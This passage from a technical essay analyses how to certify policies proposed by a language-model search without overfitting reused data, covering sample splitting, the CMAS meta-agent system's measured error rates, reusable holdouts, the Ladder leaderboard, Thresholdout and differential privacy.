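$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{2\log(250/0.05)}{12{,}200}}\approx0.037,$$

but this radius isn't valid for an adaptive search.

The repair is sample splitting: cut the record into blocks and open a new one whenever a test depends on earlier results. With a separate block for each of the 125 comparisons, there would be 97 paths in each and the radius would be 0.42. That many blocks are unnecessary, however. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis*, count rounds of adaptivity, where a round is a batch of queries that do not depend on one another's answers. The five initial comparisons form one such batch, and the two comparisons in each later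 round form another. So 61 blocks of 200 paths are enough, and the radius is

$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{2\log(250/0.05)}{200}}\approx0.29 .$$

This radius is $\sqrt{61}\approx7.8$ times the invalid one, which severely limits the search. An estimate can be one radius too low, and the safety test then subtracts another. To be sure of passing whenever the intervals hold, a policy therefore needs a true gain of at least $\xi+2\rho$. With $\rho=0.29$ that is $0.58+\xi$, on a scale where the largest possible gain is 1. Getting the radius back to 0.037 would take 12,200 paths per block, or 744,200 in all.

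The method cannot work with a short record. If a block has fewer than 18 paths, the radius exceeds 1 and no policy can pass, however well it performs. The 61 blocks need at least 1,098 paths in total, so the 100-day and 365-day histories in the experiments would be too short even if every day counted as a path.

Fewer rounds leave more data for each:

| Rounds | Comparisons | Paths per block | Valid radius | True gain sure to pass, before adding $\xi$ |
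|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 2,033 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 25 | 1,109 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 45 | 580 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 60 | 125 | 200 | 0.29 | 0.58 |

Huang and colleagues prove that the search promotes a real improvement with probability at least $1-\delta-(1-q)^J$, where $J$ is the number of rounds and $q$ is a lower limit on the chance that a round's candidate is good enough to be sure of passing both tests. If $q$ is 5%, then 60 rounds give a probability of at least 90%. This bound rises with the number of rounds if $q$ stays the same. But when the record has a fixed length, adding rounds shortens the blocks, which raises the gain a candidate needs and so lowers $q$.

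One solution is to test candidates in batches. If the model wrote ten candidates per round, and each was compared with the champion from the start of that round, it could test 60 candidates in six rounds. The record would then need to be split into only seven blocks of 1,742 paths each, and the radius would be 0.10. But the model would get feedback six times instead of 60.

Experiments by Liu and colleagues support the emphasis on rounds. Splitting gave the smallest error of the methods they tried when an analysis had 400 queries followed by one that depended on all the answers. With 400 successive rounds, they got better results by adding random noise to the answers, which limits what a search can learn from a reused window.

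Splitting is also hard to beat. In *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) found that methods based on noise beat splitting only when the dataset and the number of rounds are both large, even after they improved the guarantees for noise. This is true even though the data those methods need grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of adaptive analyses.

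Splitting gives a radius that is known to hold, but not necessarily a smaller error. For $k$ adaptive queries on $n$ data points, Smith gives the expected worst-case error of splitting as order $\sqrt{k\log k/n}$. Plain reuse has a worst-case error of at least order $\sqrt{k/n}$, so its error could be slightly smaller.

### Certifying only the final policy

A shop that will deploy only one policy doesn't need a certificate for every candidate in the search. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) describes *safe policy improvement* as using one part of the data to search for a candidate and keeping the rest for a single test. *SNPL* (2025) describes a version for policies that must do well on several outcomes at once. This version returns to the baseline policy if any lower bound falls below zero.

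Reserving half of the 12,200 paths for one comparison with the reference gives a valid radius of 0.035. This is slightly smaller than the invalid 0.037 because the bound covers one comparison instead of 125.

This design doesn't prevent the search from fitting noise in its half of the data for all 60 rounds and producing a worthless policy, which the final test would probably reject. The shop would then have its old policy and no sealed data left. If the model receives that result and writes another candidate, the shop needs new paths to test it.

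InvEvolve runs a test in every round and changes the champion only when the evidence for an improvement is strong. This guides the search more reliably, but at these sample sizes the test would also miss most improvements. For a shop with a limited record, the single final test is usually the better use of the data.

### Where new blocks come from

Once a test has used a block, the model can use that block's paths freely. This doesn't invalidate the next test if the next block is still fresh given the paths already opened. In the last round of a search with 61 blocks of 200 paths each, the model could tune its candidate on 12,000 opened paths before the candidate is tested on the final 200.

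A shop can also keep searching as new records come in, but *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data* (2024) points out that splitting can delay an analysis until enough data have arrived for another block. If each path is one day, 60 blocks of 200 paths take about 33 years to collect.

Changing demand, which InvEvolve is designed to handle, creates a further difficulty. If the blocks are consecutive stretches of the calendar, a candidate tested on January and one tested on July face different conditions, so their gains do not have a common mean $V$. Assigning days to blocks at random removes this difference, but then each sealed day lies between days the search has already used. If busy days come in runs, the search can partly predict demand on the sealed days, so they are no longer fresh. Longer paths with gaps between them reduce both problems but leave fewer paths. Overlapping windows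 would bring the dependence back.

### Independent simulation

Huang and colleagues note that they can evaluate each policy on its own fresh, independent simulations when the demand distribution is stable and known. Generating the 744,200 paths needed for a radius of 0.037 then requires only computing time.

InvEvolve reports results for a setting of this kind, with six demand distributions and 96 combinations of distribution, delivery time and cost. One rule found by the search orders only part of the shortfall when stock is a little low, and relaxes the usual cap on orders when stock is very low. Its cost was more than 2% lower than that of the strongest classical rule in 41 combinations, more than 2% higher in eight, and within 2% in the other 47.

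Simulated paths are fresh only if each test draws new random numbers. Reusing a seed reproduces the same demand, and a search with access to the scores can fit that demand just as it would fit a recorded history. Huang and colleagues tuned every policy in this comparison with a fixed random seed. If the seed also determined the demand, the tuned costs do not meet the freshness condition.

When the data come from a simulation, the bound describes performance under the simulated distribution, so a shop whose customers behave differently needs an allowance for the difference.

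### The margin for changed demand

In InvEvolve, that allowance is $\xi$. It is the largest possible difference between a policy pair's average gain under the recorded conditions and its average gain under future conditions, over all the pairs that could matter.

Nobody can compute $\xi$ in advance, because it depends on the future. Huang and colleagues estimate it from earlier periods. For each pair of policies the system had already compared, they take the absolute difference between the gain in replay and the gain over the period that followed. They recommend using the larger of two estimates. The first is a high percentile of these differences. The second comes from a model that predicts the differences from observable changes in, for example, average demand, discounts or holidays.

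These differences include random variation as well as changes in demand. Daily gains at the bread shop vary by about €8, so even if conditions never changed, the average gain over 400 recorded days would differ from the average over the next 30. The 95th percentile of that difference is about €3 a day. A margin of that size would block the rule whose lower bound was €0.26, as well as most other modest improvements.

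The differences also include overfitting, since a candidate that has fitted the noise in its replay window will do worse in the next period. The margin can offset some of the damage from reuse, but how much depends on how it is estimated. In the coin search, with 1,000 new paths for comparison, the majority vote's gain would fall from about 0.20 to about 0. A margin based on the largest past difference would be around 0.20 and would reject a policy whose lower bound is 0.07. A margin based on the 95th percentile over all 102 policies would be only about 0.09, because 101 of them are random guessers, and would still accept the majority vote in roughly one run in four.

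A policy may behave differently in use than it did in replay. One of the evolved rules, for tortilla chips, lowers its target stock by 5% once it has at least 365 days of demand history. If each replay of the 365-day window starts with an empty history, this adjustment does not run until the evaluation period, so the replay could not have tested it. In the evaluation period, the rule's costs were still 10.3% below those of the best classical rule.

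*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) handles change by forecasting. Its method estimates the trend in each policy's performance, extends it into the future, and adopts a candidate only if it is likely to beat the existing safe policy then. It also splits the data between the search and the safety test. A forecast can follow a steady drift that would require a very wide fixed margin, but it depends on the trend continuing. If a supermarket opens across the street from the bread shop, the old trend and a percentile of past differences may both fail to predict the change.

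## CMAS: overlapping windows and measured error rates

InvEvolve's proof requires a new block of data in every round, and few organisations have that much data. *Conservative Meta-Agent Search* (Alzahrani, 2026) describes a system from October 2026 that reuses most of its data from one round to the next. Alzahrani measures the system's error rate in a simulator instead of giving a proof.

In CMAS, a policy is the design of a team of AI agents that manages a simulated investment portfolio. It specifies which specialists belong to the team, who passes work to whom, how the team combines its answers and how much computing it may use. The team trades every week. Once a month, a language model reads an archive of earlier designs and their results and proposes eight candidates, each a single edit to a design. CMAS replays the candidates and the incumbent design over a 26-week window. If the best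 candidate scores well enough, it replaces the incumbent, starting with a simulated trial period during which CMAS can return to the old design.

### The same market for both designs

Candidate and incumbent face the same market path, with the same data and random seeds. This technique, known as common random numbers, removes luck that affects both designs. If $X$ is the candidate's result and $Y$ the incumbent's, then

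$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y)=\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Y)-2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y),$$

so the more closely the two rise and fall together, the less their difference varies. The bread shop's replay was paired in this way. On its four days, the earnings from 10 and 12 loaves have variances of about 25 and 90. If the owner had tested the two rules on separate days, the difference would have a variance of 115. But both rules did badly on the slow first day, and the variance of the paired gains is only 23.

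In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) measured the effect in an economic simulator, comparing tax policies with and without a basic income. With 44 runs, the paired 95% interval for the change in wealth inequality ran from −0.052 to −0.027. The interval for independent runs ran from −0.097 to 0.018, so it included both decreases and increases in inequality.

Pairing does not remove the randomness inside the agents. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, proves that when the policies' own random choices stay independent, pairing removes only the environment's share of the variance from the difference. Jin and Gao (2026), in *Gradient Estimation for LLM-Embedded Simulation Optimization*, show that two calls to a language model can produce different actions even when the rest of the simulation is identical, and that one such difference can change everything after it. The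 specialists in CMAS are language models whose answers are partly random, so some of the noise remains. Pairing still helped, since false acceptances rose from 3.4% to 6.1% of updates without it.

### A proof for a frozen pool

Let $\bar D_c$ be candidate $c$'s average gain over the incumbent in the replay window, and $r_c$ its confidence radius. CMAS promotes a candidate only if $\bar D_c-r_c$ exceeds a margin $\epsilon$ of 0.02.

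Alzahrani's Proposition 1 covers an idealised version in which the pool of $n$ candidates is fixed before the test window is drawn, and each radius is valid with error probability $\delta/n$. Under these assumptions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every promoted candidate has a true gain above $\epsilon$. The proof, like InvEvolve's, conditions on the pool, applies the radius to each candidate, then adds the $n$ error probabilities.

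The radius that CMAS actually uses is

$$r_c=\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V_c\log(2n/\delta)}{b}},$$

where $\hat V_c$ is the sample variance of the gains over blocks of four weeks, and $b$ is an estimate of how many independent blocks the window is worth. In Alzahrani's example, $\hat V_c=0.00018$, $b=5.8$, $n=8$ and $\delta=0.05$, which gives a radius of 0.019. A candidate with an average gain of 0.045 then scores 0.026 and wins promotion. Alzahrani says plainly that this score is not a confidence bound, and lists the ways in which CMAS departs from the proposition.

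### Weeks the archive already covers

Updates are about four weeks apart, so consecutive windows share about 22 of their 26 weeks, and each week is used in about six tests. CMAS freezes the pool before scoring it, and a candidate's own scores cannot influence its design. But the archive already holds results from earlier windows, which cover most of the new one.

This breaks the first step of the proof. Given the pool, the candidates are fixed, but the 22 old weeks are not fresh data for them, because the model wrote the candidates after receiving results for similar designs from those weeks. Suppose a design with no real advantage happened to gain 0.05 on average over the old weeks, and the model proposes a close copy. The copy's expected gain is 0 in the four new weeks, but about 0.042 over the whole window. With a radius of 0.019, it would usually look good enough to promote. Freezing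 the pool would suffice if it happened before the data were collected, but here it happens only before the scoring.

Overlap can also work against a candidate. If the incumbent was promoted by luck, the weeks in which it did well by chance stay in the window for several months, and challengers have to beat its inflated record.

One of Alzahrani's comparisons suggests that the reuse did little harm in this simulator. When a random generator, which does not exploit earlier results, replaced the language model, the rate of false acceptance was 3.2%, close to the model's 3.4%. The likely reason is the narrow search space. A design has at most six kinds of specialist, ten links and a few settings from short lists, so it has little room to fit individual weeks in the way the coin search fitted individual paths. A model that could write arbitrary code would have far more room, but Alzahrani excluded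 that option.

### A radius from six blocks

The remaining departures invalidate the second step, the radius for a single candidate. Market conditions persist from week to week, so the gains are not independent. The estimate $b$, which has a median of 5.8 blocks per window, is meant to correct for this. If the blocks in the example were equivalent to only three independent blocks, the radius would be 0.026 and the candidate would fail.

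*An Empirical Bernstein Inequality for Dependent Data in Hilbert Spaces and Applications* (Mirzaei, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) gives a valid bound for dependent data by cutting $n$ observations into blocks of length $\tau$ and treating every second block as independent. This leaves an effective sample of $n/(2\tau)$, or about three for 26 weeks of data in four-week blocks. The bound also needs an allowance for the dependence that remains across the gaps. When the process is unknown, analysts have to choose that allowance largely by judging what is plausible.

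Dependence in the data also makes reuse more dangerous. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) considers correlated data on which any question fixed in advance still gets an accurate answer. When later questions depend on earlier answers, noise-based methods can accurately answer a number of questions roughly proportional to the sample size, rather than to its square as with independent data.

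The variance is a further problem, because CMAS estimates it from about six blocks and then treats it as known. Six independent values from a normal distribution give a standard deviation less than half the true one about 6% of the time. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound that does allow for an estimated variance. For independent gains within an interval of width $R$, its radius is

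$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V_c\log(2n/\delta)}{b}}+\frac{7R\log(2n/\delta)}{3(b-1)} .$$

CMAS keeps the first term and drops the second, the one that protects against rare large values a small sample may miss. Alzahrani computes a similar range term as about 0.45, while promoted candidates had average gains of 0.028 to 0.048, so CMAS would never have changed anything with the full bound. With Alzahrani's limits of ±0.15 for a gain, Maurer and Pontil's formula would require about 250 independent blocks to bring the radius down to 0.019, which is nearly 20 years of data for one test.

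The shorter formula subtracts 3.4 standard errors. Even with six independent, normally distributed blocks, the chance of an overestimate that large is about 1% per candidate under Student's $t$ distribution. The union bound for eight candidates is then about 8%, somewhat above the intended 5%.

CMAS also trims extreme gains to a cutoff chosen on earlier data, so the average estimates the mean of the trimmed gains instead of the true mean. Trimming affected 1.2% of blocks, mostly during market shocks, when a fragile design would lose most. Because gains are limited to ±0.15, trimming shifts the average by less than 0.002, so this departure probably matters least.

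### Counting false acceptances

Because the market is simulated, Alzahrani can estimate a candidate's true gain by running it on 50 new paths. A promotion counts as a false acceptance if that gain is at most 0.02, even if the candidate is slightly better than the incumbent.

The test used 96 streams, each a simulated market history with about 22 monthly updates. Alzahrani reports rates and reconstructs approximate counts from them:

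| Outcome | Count | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptances, per update | 72 | 2,112 updates | 3.4% |
| False acceptances, per promotion | 72 | 1,225 promotions | 5.9% |
| Streams with at least one false acceptance | 11 | 96 streams | 11.4% |
| Promotions with a true gain below zero | 8 | 2,112 updates | 0.4% |

The 5% target applies to the first row. An operator who has just seen a promotion would care more about the second.

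The counts also show that the errors cluster. The 72 false acceptances fell in 11 streams, which averaged six or seven each, and the other 85 streams had none. Independent errors at the same rate would have appeared in about half of the streams. The overlap between windows may explain the clustering, since a lucky stretch stays in the window for about six updates and could produce several false acceptances in a row.

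The measured rate of 3.4% is less certain than it would be with 2,112 independent updates, because the updates are clustered within streams. Alzahrani's interval of 2.7% to 4.3% assumes that all updates are independent. Treating each stream as one observation widens the interval to roughly 1.5% to 5.3%, so the data do not rule out a true rate slightly above the target.

In a second experiment, Alzahrani gave every update fresh paths that overlapped with no others, and kept the score and margin unchanged. This removes the first departure and leaves the rest, so it is a fairly direct check on the makeshift radius. The error rate was 4.8%, close to the target, but Alzahrani does not state how many updates the rerun contained. Even 2,112 independent updates would leave an uncertainty of about one percentage point either way. Oddly, the rate went up when the overlap was removed, which could be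 due to inflated incumbents in the main experiment or to chance.

### From one update to a whole run

A 5% limit on the chance of a false acceptance at each update gives little assurance over 22 updates. The union bound is 110%, which is no limit, and even if the updates were independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance would be 68%. The observed rate was much lower, at 11.4% of streams, because the errors cluster, but the method does not guarantee that they will cluster elsewhere.

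Clustering doesn't change the expected number of errors, which grows with the length of the run. At 3.4% per update, the expected number is 0.75 over 22 months and about two over five years. Dividing the 5% among the 22 updates would widen the radius by about a quarter, but Alzahrani does not do this in the reported runs.

### What the simulator can support

Alzahrani chose the block length, trimming point, margin and pool size on validation data and froze them before running the final test, so the 3.4% error rate is not the best of many attempts on the test streams. Without the correction for eight candidates, the rate rose to 8.4%. On unfamiliar market conditions and other held-out settings, the rate was 4.1%.

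All of these figures are averages from a simulator that Alzahrani designed, with five types of market regime arranged in eight sequences. When a pool contains a clearly better design, that design will usually win, which leaves little opportunity for a false acceptance. But a confidence bound would have to hold even in a month when all eight candidates were worthless.

Medical statisticians face the same question with clinical trials that change course as results arrive. The draft guideline ICH E20, which the US drug regulator FDA published in 2025, says trials should control false positives at a threshold set in advance. It also says that, for some designs, only simulation can measure the bias of the estimates. But simulating from a best guess can mislead. In one example in *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2025), treating estimated averages as the true ones produced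 error rates up to 12% larger than desired.

Simulation can prove a bound on the error rate under stronger conditions. Yang, Thompson and Sklar (2022), in *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods*, simulate a trial on a fine grid of possible response rates, then use a theorem that limits how fast the error rate can change between grid points. For a trial with four treatment arms, this guarantees a false positive rate of at most 2.5% for all response rates between roughly a quarter and three quarters. The theorem assumes a family of probability models that includes the true one, which is reasonable when patients either respond or don't. Nobody has such a family for financial markets, and CMAS's eight sequences are isolated points with no known limit on how much the error rate can change between them.

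### When the objective is wrong

The gain that CMAS tests includes returns, running costs, trading and the cost of switching designs. It leaves out the variability of returns, the worst losses and the largest fall from a peak, because these cannot be summed block by block. Separate checks reject designs that break hard risk limits, but a candidate can still improve the tested gain while reducing the full objective. This happened in 1.2% of updates, or about 25.

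In another experiment, Alzahrani rewarded returns alone. A gap opened between the designs' performance in the simulated trial period and their performance after full deployment, and it kept growing. The gap did not keep growing under the complete objective. A confidence radius does not prevent this problem, because it limits only the error in estimating the chosen gain. Fresh windows and a valid bound would only have certified more reliably that the new designs earned higher returns.

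## The reusable holdout: limiting what the search learns

InvEvolve and CMAS both show the language model how its earlier candidates scored, and those scores make reused paths unsafe. A search can keep testing candidates on one set of paths if it learns very little about them. The paths are hidden from the search, and a separate program replays each candidate on them and returns only a short answer. Dwork and colleagues call a set used this way a reusable holdout.

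### Counting the candidates a search could reach

Suppose a search receives only one bit per round about the sealed paths, accept or reject. There is one possible first candidate, because it can't depend on those paths. The second can depend on one bit, so there are at most two possibilities for it, then four for the third, and $2^{j-1}$ for the candidate in round $j$. A search could therefore reach at most $1+2+4=7$ candidates in three rounds, and $2^J-1$ in $J$ rounds.

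In principle, someone could list all of these before opening the data, so the union bound holds for whichever ones the search reaches. Nobody has to write out the list, because the formula uses only its length.

The randomness in a language model's word choices doesn't add possible candidates, because fixing the random seed fixes the tree of candidates. The bound holds for every seed, so it also holds on average over seeds, provided the seed is independent of the sealed paths.

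Take the search from InvEvolve, with 60 rounds and two comparisons in each, and suppose the starting champion is fixed. The earlier bits determine both the candidate and the champion it faces, so the number of possible comparisons is $N=2(2^{60}-1)$, about $2.3\times10^{18}$. With 12,200 paths, gains between −1 and 1, and $\delta=0.05$, the radius is

$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2N/\delta)}{12{,}200}}\approx0.087 .$$

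Separate blocks gave a radius of 0.29. The smallest true gain that is sure to pass the safety test, before adding the allowance for changed demand, falls from 0.58 to 0.17. If the sealed paths also decide which of six policies is the first champion, the tree is six times as large and the radius is 0.088.

The saving comes from what each round adds. To reach a radius $\rho$ with this design takes about

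$$m=\frac{2}{\rho^2}\left(J\log2+\log\frac4\delta\right)$$

paths, so another round adds $\log 2\approx0.69$ inside the bracket. With separate blocks, every round needs its own block, and the corresponding figure is about 8.5. A radius of 0.037 would take about 66,000 paths instead of 744,200.

The same count corrects the bound for the coin search, because the radius that covers all $2^{101}$ possible votes is 0.38, well above the false gain of 0.20. Adding voters can't push the false gain past the radius, since with $k$ voters and $m$ paths the false gain is at most about $0.64\sqrt{k/m}$ and the radius is at least $1.18\sqrt{k/m}$.

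Dwork and colleagues state the general rule in terms of description length, the number of bits needed to record everything the search has learned. If those bits can take $M$ different values, and a bound fails with probability at most $\beta$ for any fixed candidate, then it fails with probability at most $M\beta$ for the candidate the search picks. Their proof holds for any data distribution, so the rule also applies to dependent records such as the weekly returns in CMAS.

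But it does need a very reliable bound for a single candidate. With 60 rounds, the failure probability of each comparison must be no more than about $2\times10^{-20}$. Hoeffding's inequality can guarantee this for independent, bounded gains, but a normal approximation based on six blocks of market data is almost uninformative about events that rare.

### Stopping after a few acceptances

Most candidates in a search fail, and a long run of rejections conveys little information. If the search stops at its first acceptance, it can reach round $j$ only after $j-1$ rejections. The tree of possible histories is then a single line of 60 candidates, and the confidence bounds don't need to be any wider than if all 60 had been written in advance.

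*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes this design for scientists who want to explore data before choosing a hypothesis. The scientist may do anything with the open part of the data, but a test on the sealed part returns only "true" or "false", with no p-value or other hint of how close the result was. The number of false hypotheses the sealed part can reject is exponential in the sample size, as long as the scientist stops after confirming a few.

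They point out that a scientist could get the same list of hypotheses without any feedback, by pretending that each one had failed and then thinking of the next. That would waste effort, because the scientist wouldn't know when to stop. With a language model, it would waste only computing time. A shop could therefore tell the model after each rule that the rule was rejected, continue until it had all 60, and then test them together.

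Allowing more acceptances makes the tree grow. These figures are for 60 rounds with two comparisons each, on the same 12,200 paths:

| The search stops after | Candidates it could reach | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 acceptance | 60 | 0.037 |
| 2 acceptances | 1,830 | 0.044 |
| 5 acceptances | 6.0 million | 0.057 |
| 10 acceptances | 93 billion | 0.070 |
| 60 rounds, with no limit on acceptances | $1.2\times10^{18}$ | 0.087 |

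### What must stay sealed

The count has to include everything the searcher learns from the sealed paths. If each round returned a score between −1 and 1, rounded to two decimals, instead of a single bit, there would be 201 possible answers and the radius would rise from 0.087 to 0.23. If the program returned the accept-or-reject bit and, to help with debugging, the number of the path on which the candidate did worst, the radius would be 0.31, which is worse than using separate blocks.

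A bound that counts possible search histories gives no protection if the searcher has read the raw data. There are then as many possible histories as possible datasets, and a confidence radius wide enough to cover them all would be useless. The experiments in InvEvolve have this problem, since the model could open the demand file. To use the bound, a shop would have to give the model one set of records to study and hold out another set that the model can't reach. The bound also wouldn't apply if the model's training text included the held-out records, or if a manager had reworded the model's instructions after looking at scores on those records.

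### The Ladder

A public leaderboard has to show scores, so a single bit of feedback isn't enough. But it needs to show only the best score so far, and a score between 0 and 1 can improve by a large step only a few times. Blum and Hardt's Ladder relies on this limit.

The organiser chooses a step size $\eta$. When a new entry arrives, the program computes its error rate on the hidden labels. If this rate is more than $\eta$ below the best published rate, the program publishes it, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise the program shows the previous best rate again, and the entrant learns only that the entry did not improve on that rate by more than $\eta$.

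There can be at most about $1/\eta$ improvements. A list of the rounds in which they occurred and the rates published then describes the whole history, and takes about $(1/\eta+2)\log_2(4k/\eta)$ bits for $k$ entries. With a suitable step size $\eta$, a union bound over all such histories gives an error of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ for $n$ labels. The number of entries appears only inside the logarithm, whereas the error of an ordinary leaderboard under the voting attack grows with $\sqrt k$.

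The guarantee is still loose for competitions of ordinary size. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 entries, Blum and Hardt's formula allows an error of about 0.22 even at the best step size, and pure guessing has an error rate of only 0.5. They also prove that no leaderboard can have a worst-case error below order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, which leaves a gap between the upper and lower bounds.

For practical use, they replaced the fixed step with a test that publishes a new score when the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two entries. They call this test heuristic because it ignores both the adaptivity and the number of tests. In the voting attack on 4,000 labels, the published score was still off by no more than one would expect for the best of that many random guesses. Each new record makes the next one harder to reach by luck, so $k$ random entries produce only about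 $\log k$ records from which to build a vote.

Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to rerun a real contest with 1,785 usable entries from 200 teams. Among the top ten, two entries swapped places in the final ranking and three moved in the public one. The contest had little overfitting, so the rerun shows that the Ladder does little harm when a leaderboard is already reliable. The evidence that it protects a leaderboard from overfitting comes from the attack.

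The drawback is that most entrants get no score. A program searching for better policies would be told that its candidate didn't beat the champion, but not whether it came close.

### Noise and differential privacy

Another way to limit what a search learns is to add random noise to each answer. The theory comes from differential privacy, which computer scientists developed so that analysts could publish results about a group without revealing anything much about one person. Let $S$ and $S'$ be two datasets that differ in a single record. A randomised procedure $A$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $E$ of possible outputs,

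$$P(A(S)\in E)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(A(S')\in E).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, replacing one record changes the probability of any output by at most about 1%.

An average is easy to make differentially private. With 12,200 paths and gains between −1 and 1, replacing one path changes the replay estimate by at most $2/12{,}200\approx0.00016$. Adding noise of scale $0.00016/\varepsilon$ from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at 0 and exponential tails, makes the estimate $\varepsilon$-differentially private. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the scale is about 0.016.

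Anything computed from private answers is also private. So if the search receives only private answers, the candidate it writes is private too, however the search works. This property makes the method useful here, because nobody has to understand how a language model uses its feedback.

Why should privacy prevent overfitting? Suppose the policy's score on a path lies between 0 and 1, and consider one recorded path $x$. Imagine rerunning the search with $x$ replaced by a new path. By the definition, the policy's expected score on $x$ in the original run is at most $e^\varepsilon$ times its expected score on $x$ in the rerun. But the rerun never used $x$, so there $x$ is fresh data, and the expected score on it equals the policy's true value on average. The same argument works for each path, and therefore

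$$E[\text{replay estimate}]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,E[\text{true value}].$$

At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the replay estimate is on average at most about 1% too high.

A confidence bound must limit the probability of a large error, not just the average error. Dwork and colleagues show that if the search is $\tau$-differentially private, the replay estimate on $n$ independent paths exceeds the true value by $\tau$ or more with probability at most $3e^{-\tau^2n}$. For a policy fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives $e^{-2\tau^2n}$. Adaptivity therefore roughly doubles the data needed for the same guarantee, provided the search is this private.

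Keeping the answers private over many rounds requires more data. Adding the privacy parameters of $k$ answers at level $\varepsilon_0$ bounds their combined level by $k\varepsilon_0$, but a sharper theorem gives a bound of about $\sqrt k\,\varepsilon_0$, ignoring logarithmic factors. To keep the total at $\tau$, each answer must have $\varepsilon_0=\tau/\sqrt k$, which requires noise of about $\sqrt k/(n\tau)$. That noise must also be smaller than $\tau$, so $n$ must be at least about $\sqrt k/\tau^2$. Doubling the number of paths therefore allows about four times as many questions. Liu and colleagues give an error of $k^{1/4}/\sqrt n$ with well-chosen noise, compared with $\sqrt{k/n}$ for plain averages.

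### Thresholdout

Noise on every answer is wasteful if most candidates have not overfitted. Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues designed for this case, uses an open training set as well as the sealed holdout. The analyst sets a threshold $T$, a noise scale $\sigma$ and a limit on the number of corrections. The program then works as follows:

1. It adds Laplace noise of scale $2\sigma$ to $T$.
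2. For each candidate, it computes the average score on the training set and on the holdout, and adds fresh noise of scale $4\sigma$ to the threshold.
3. If the two averages differ by no more than the noisy threshold, it reports the training average, which the analyst could have computed alone.
4. Otherwise it reports the holdout average plus noise of scale $\sigma$, draws new noise for $T$, and counts one correction.
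5. When it has used up all its corrections, it stops answering.

When a candidate's training result agrees with the holdout, the analyst learns only that it agrees. The analyst receives a number from the holdout only when the candidate has overfitted the training set, and the correction limit restricts how often that can happen. In theory, the number of candidates can be exponential in the holdout's size, provided the number of corrections grows more slowly than the square of that size.

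To show the effect, Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records. Each record had 10,000 attributes of pure noise and a label of +1 or −1 chosen by a coin toss, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and an absolute value of at least $1/\sqrt n=0.01$ in each. She then predicted the label by a vote of the 500 remaining attributes with the largest training correlations.

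With an ordinary holdout, this classifier appeared to be right more than 63% of the time on both sets, averaged over 100 runs. We can derive this figure the same way as for the coin search. About 500 of the attributes, or 5%, pass the filter by chance. Their correlation with the label on the holdout averages 0.015, so the vote favours the right label by about 7.6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 22. The vote is therefore right 63% of the time.

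When the analyst consulted the holdout through Thresholdout with threshold $T=0.04$, the analyst essentially did not overfit to it. The reported accuracy could still be off by up to 0.04, because Thresholdout returns the training average whenever it is within the threshold of the holdout average. In a second simulation, 20 of the attributes did carry a weak signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

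The guarantee doesn't cover these simulations. Dwork and colleagues say they used a smaller threshold and less noise than the proof requires, and they replaced the Laplace noise with normal noise. The proof's constants are very large. For 60 tests, five corrections, an accuracy of 0.1 and an error probability of 5%, their formula requires about 6.5 million holdout records, while separate blocks would need about 23,000. With the same five corrections, the formula starts to require fewer records than separate blocks at around 16,000 tests.

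Thresholdout also suits some searches better than others. Nakkiran and Błasiok object that it uses up some of its holdout budget on each bad hypothesis that overfits the open data, and an unrestricted search may produce many of those. Their own design uses its budget mainly on the hypotheses it accepts. A policy search that proposes 60 rules and adopts two or three is closer to the kind of search their design suits.

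### How many questions one dataset can answer

By adding noise to its answers, a fast program can answer about $n^2$ adaptive questions from $n$ independent records. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast program can answer many more. These are orders of magnitude for a fixed accuracy, and they assume an opponent who is trying to make the program fail. If the set of possible records is not too large and computing time is unlimited, the number of questions can be exponential in $n$.

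The noise must be random to protect against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, showing that such an opponent can force any deterministic program into an error above 0.1 within about $n\log n$ questions. They obtained the general proof with the help of ChatGPT.

The attack identifies the program's dataset by elimination. The opponent knows the program's code, so it can work out what the program would answer for every possible dataset. It considers questions of the form "what share of the population has a number of $j$ or lower?", raising $j$ one step at a time, so the correct answer climbs from 0 to 1. In the simplest case, the program receives only a question's values on its own records, so a step can change its answer only if its dataset contains record $j$. At some $j, therefore,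 the program would answer above 0.5 for a good share of the remaining datasets and at most 0.5 for another good share. The opponent asks that question, and any reply rules out a fixed fraction of the possibilities. After about $n\log n$ such questions, the opponent knows the dataset and can ask a question that fits only those records.

A program with $b$ random bits fails after about $n\log n+b$ questions, so reaching $n^2$ takes roughly $n^2$ random bits. But if the opponent has realistic computing power, a deterministic program can extract a few random bits from the data and stretch them with a cryptographic generator, which brings the limit back to about $n^2$. The theorem therefore restricts an ordinary policy search less than it first appears to. The accept-or-reject count is also deterministic, and the number of rounds it supports at a fixed radius grows in proportion to the number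 of paths. Its guarantee, however, holds against any opponent who sees only the accept-or-reject bits, whatever the opponent's computing power.

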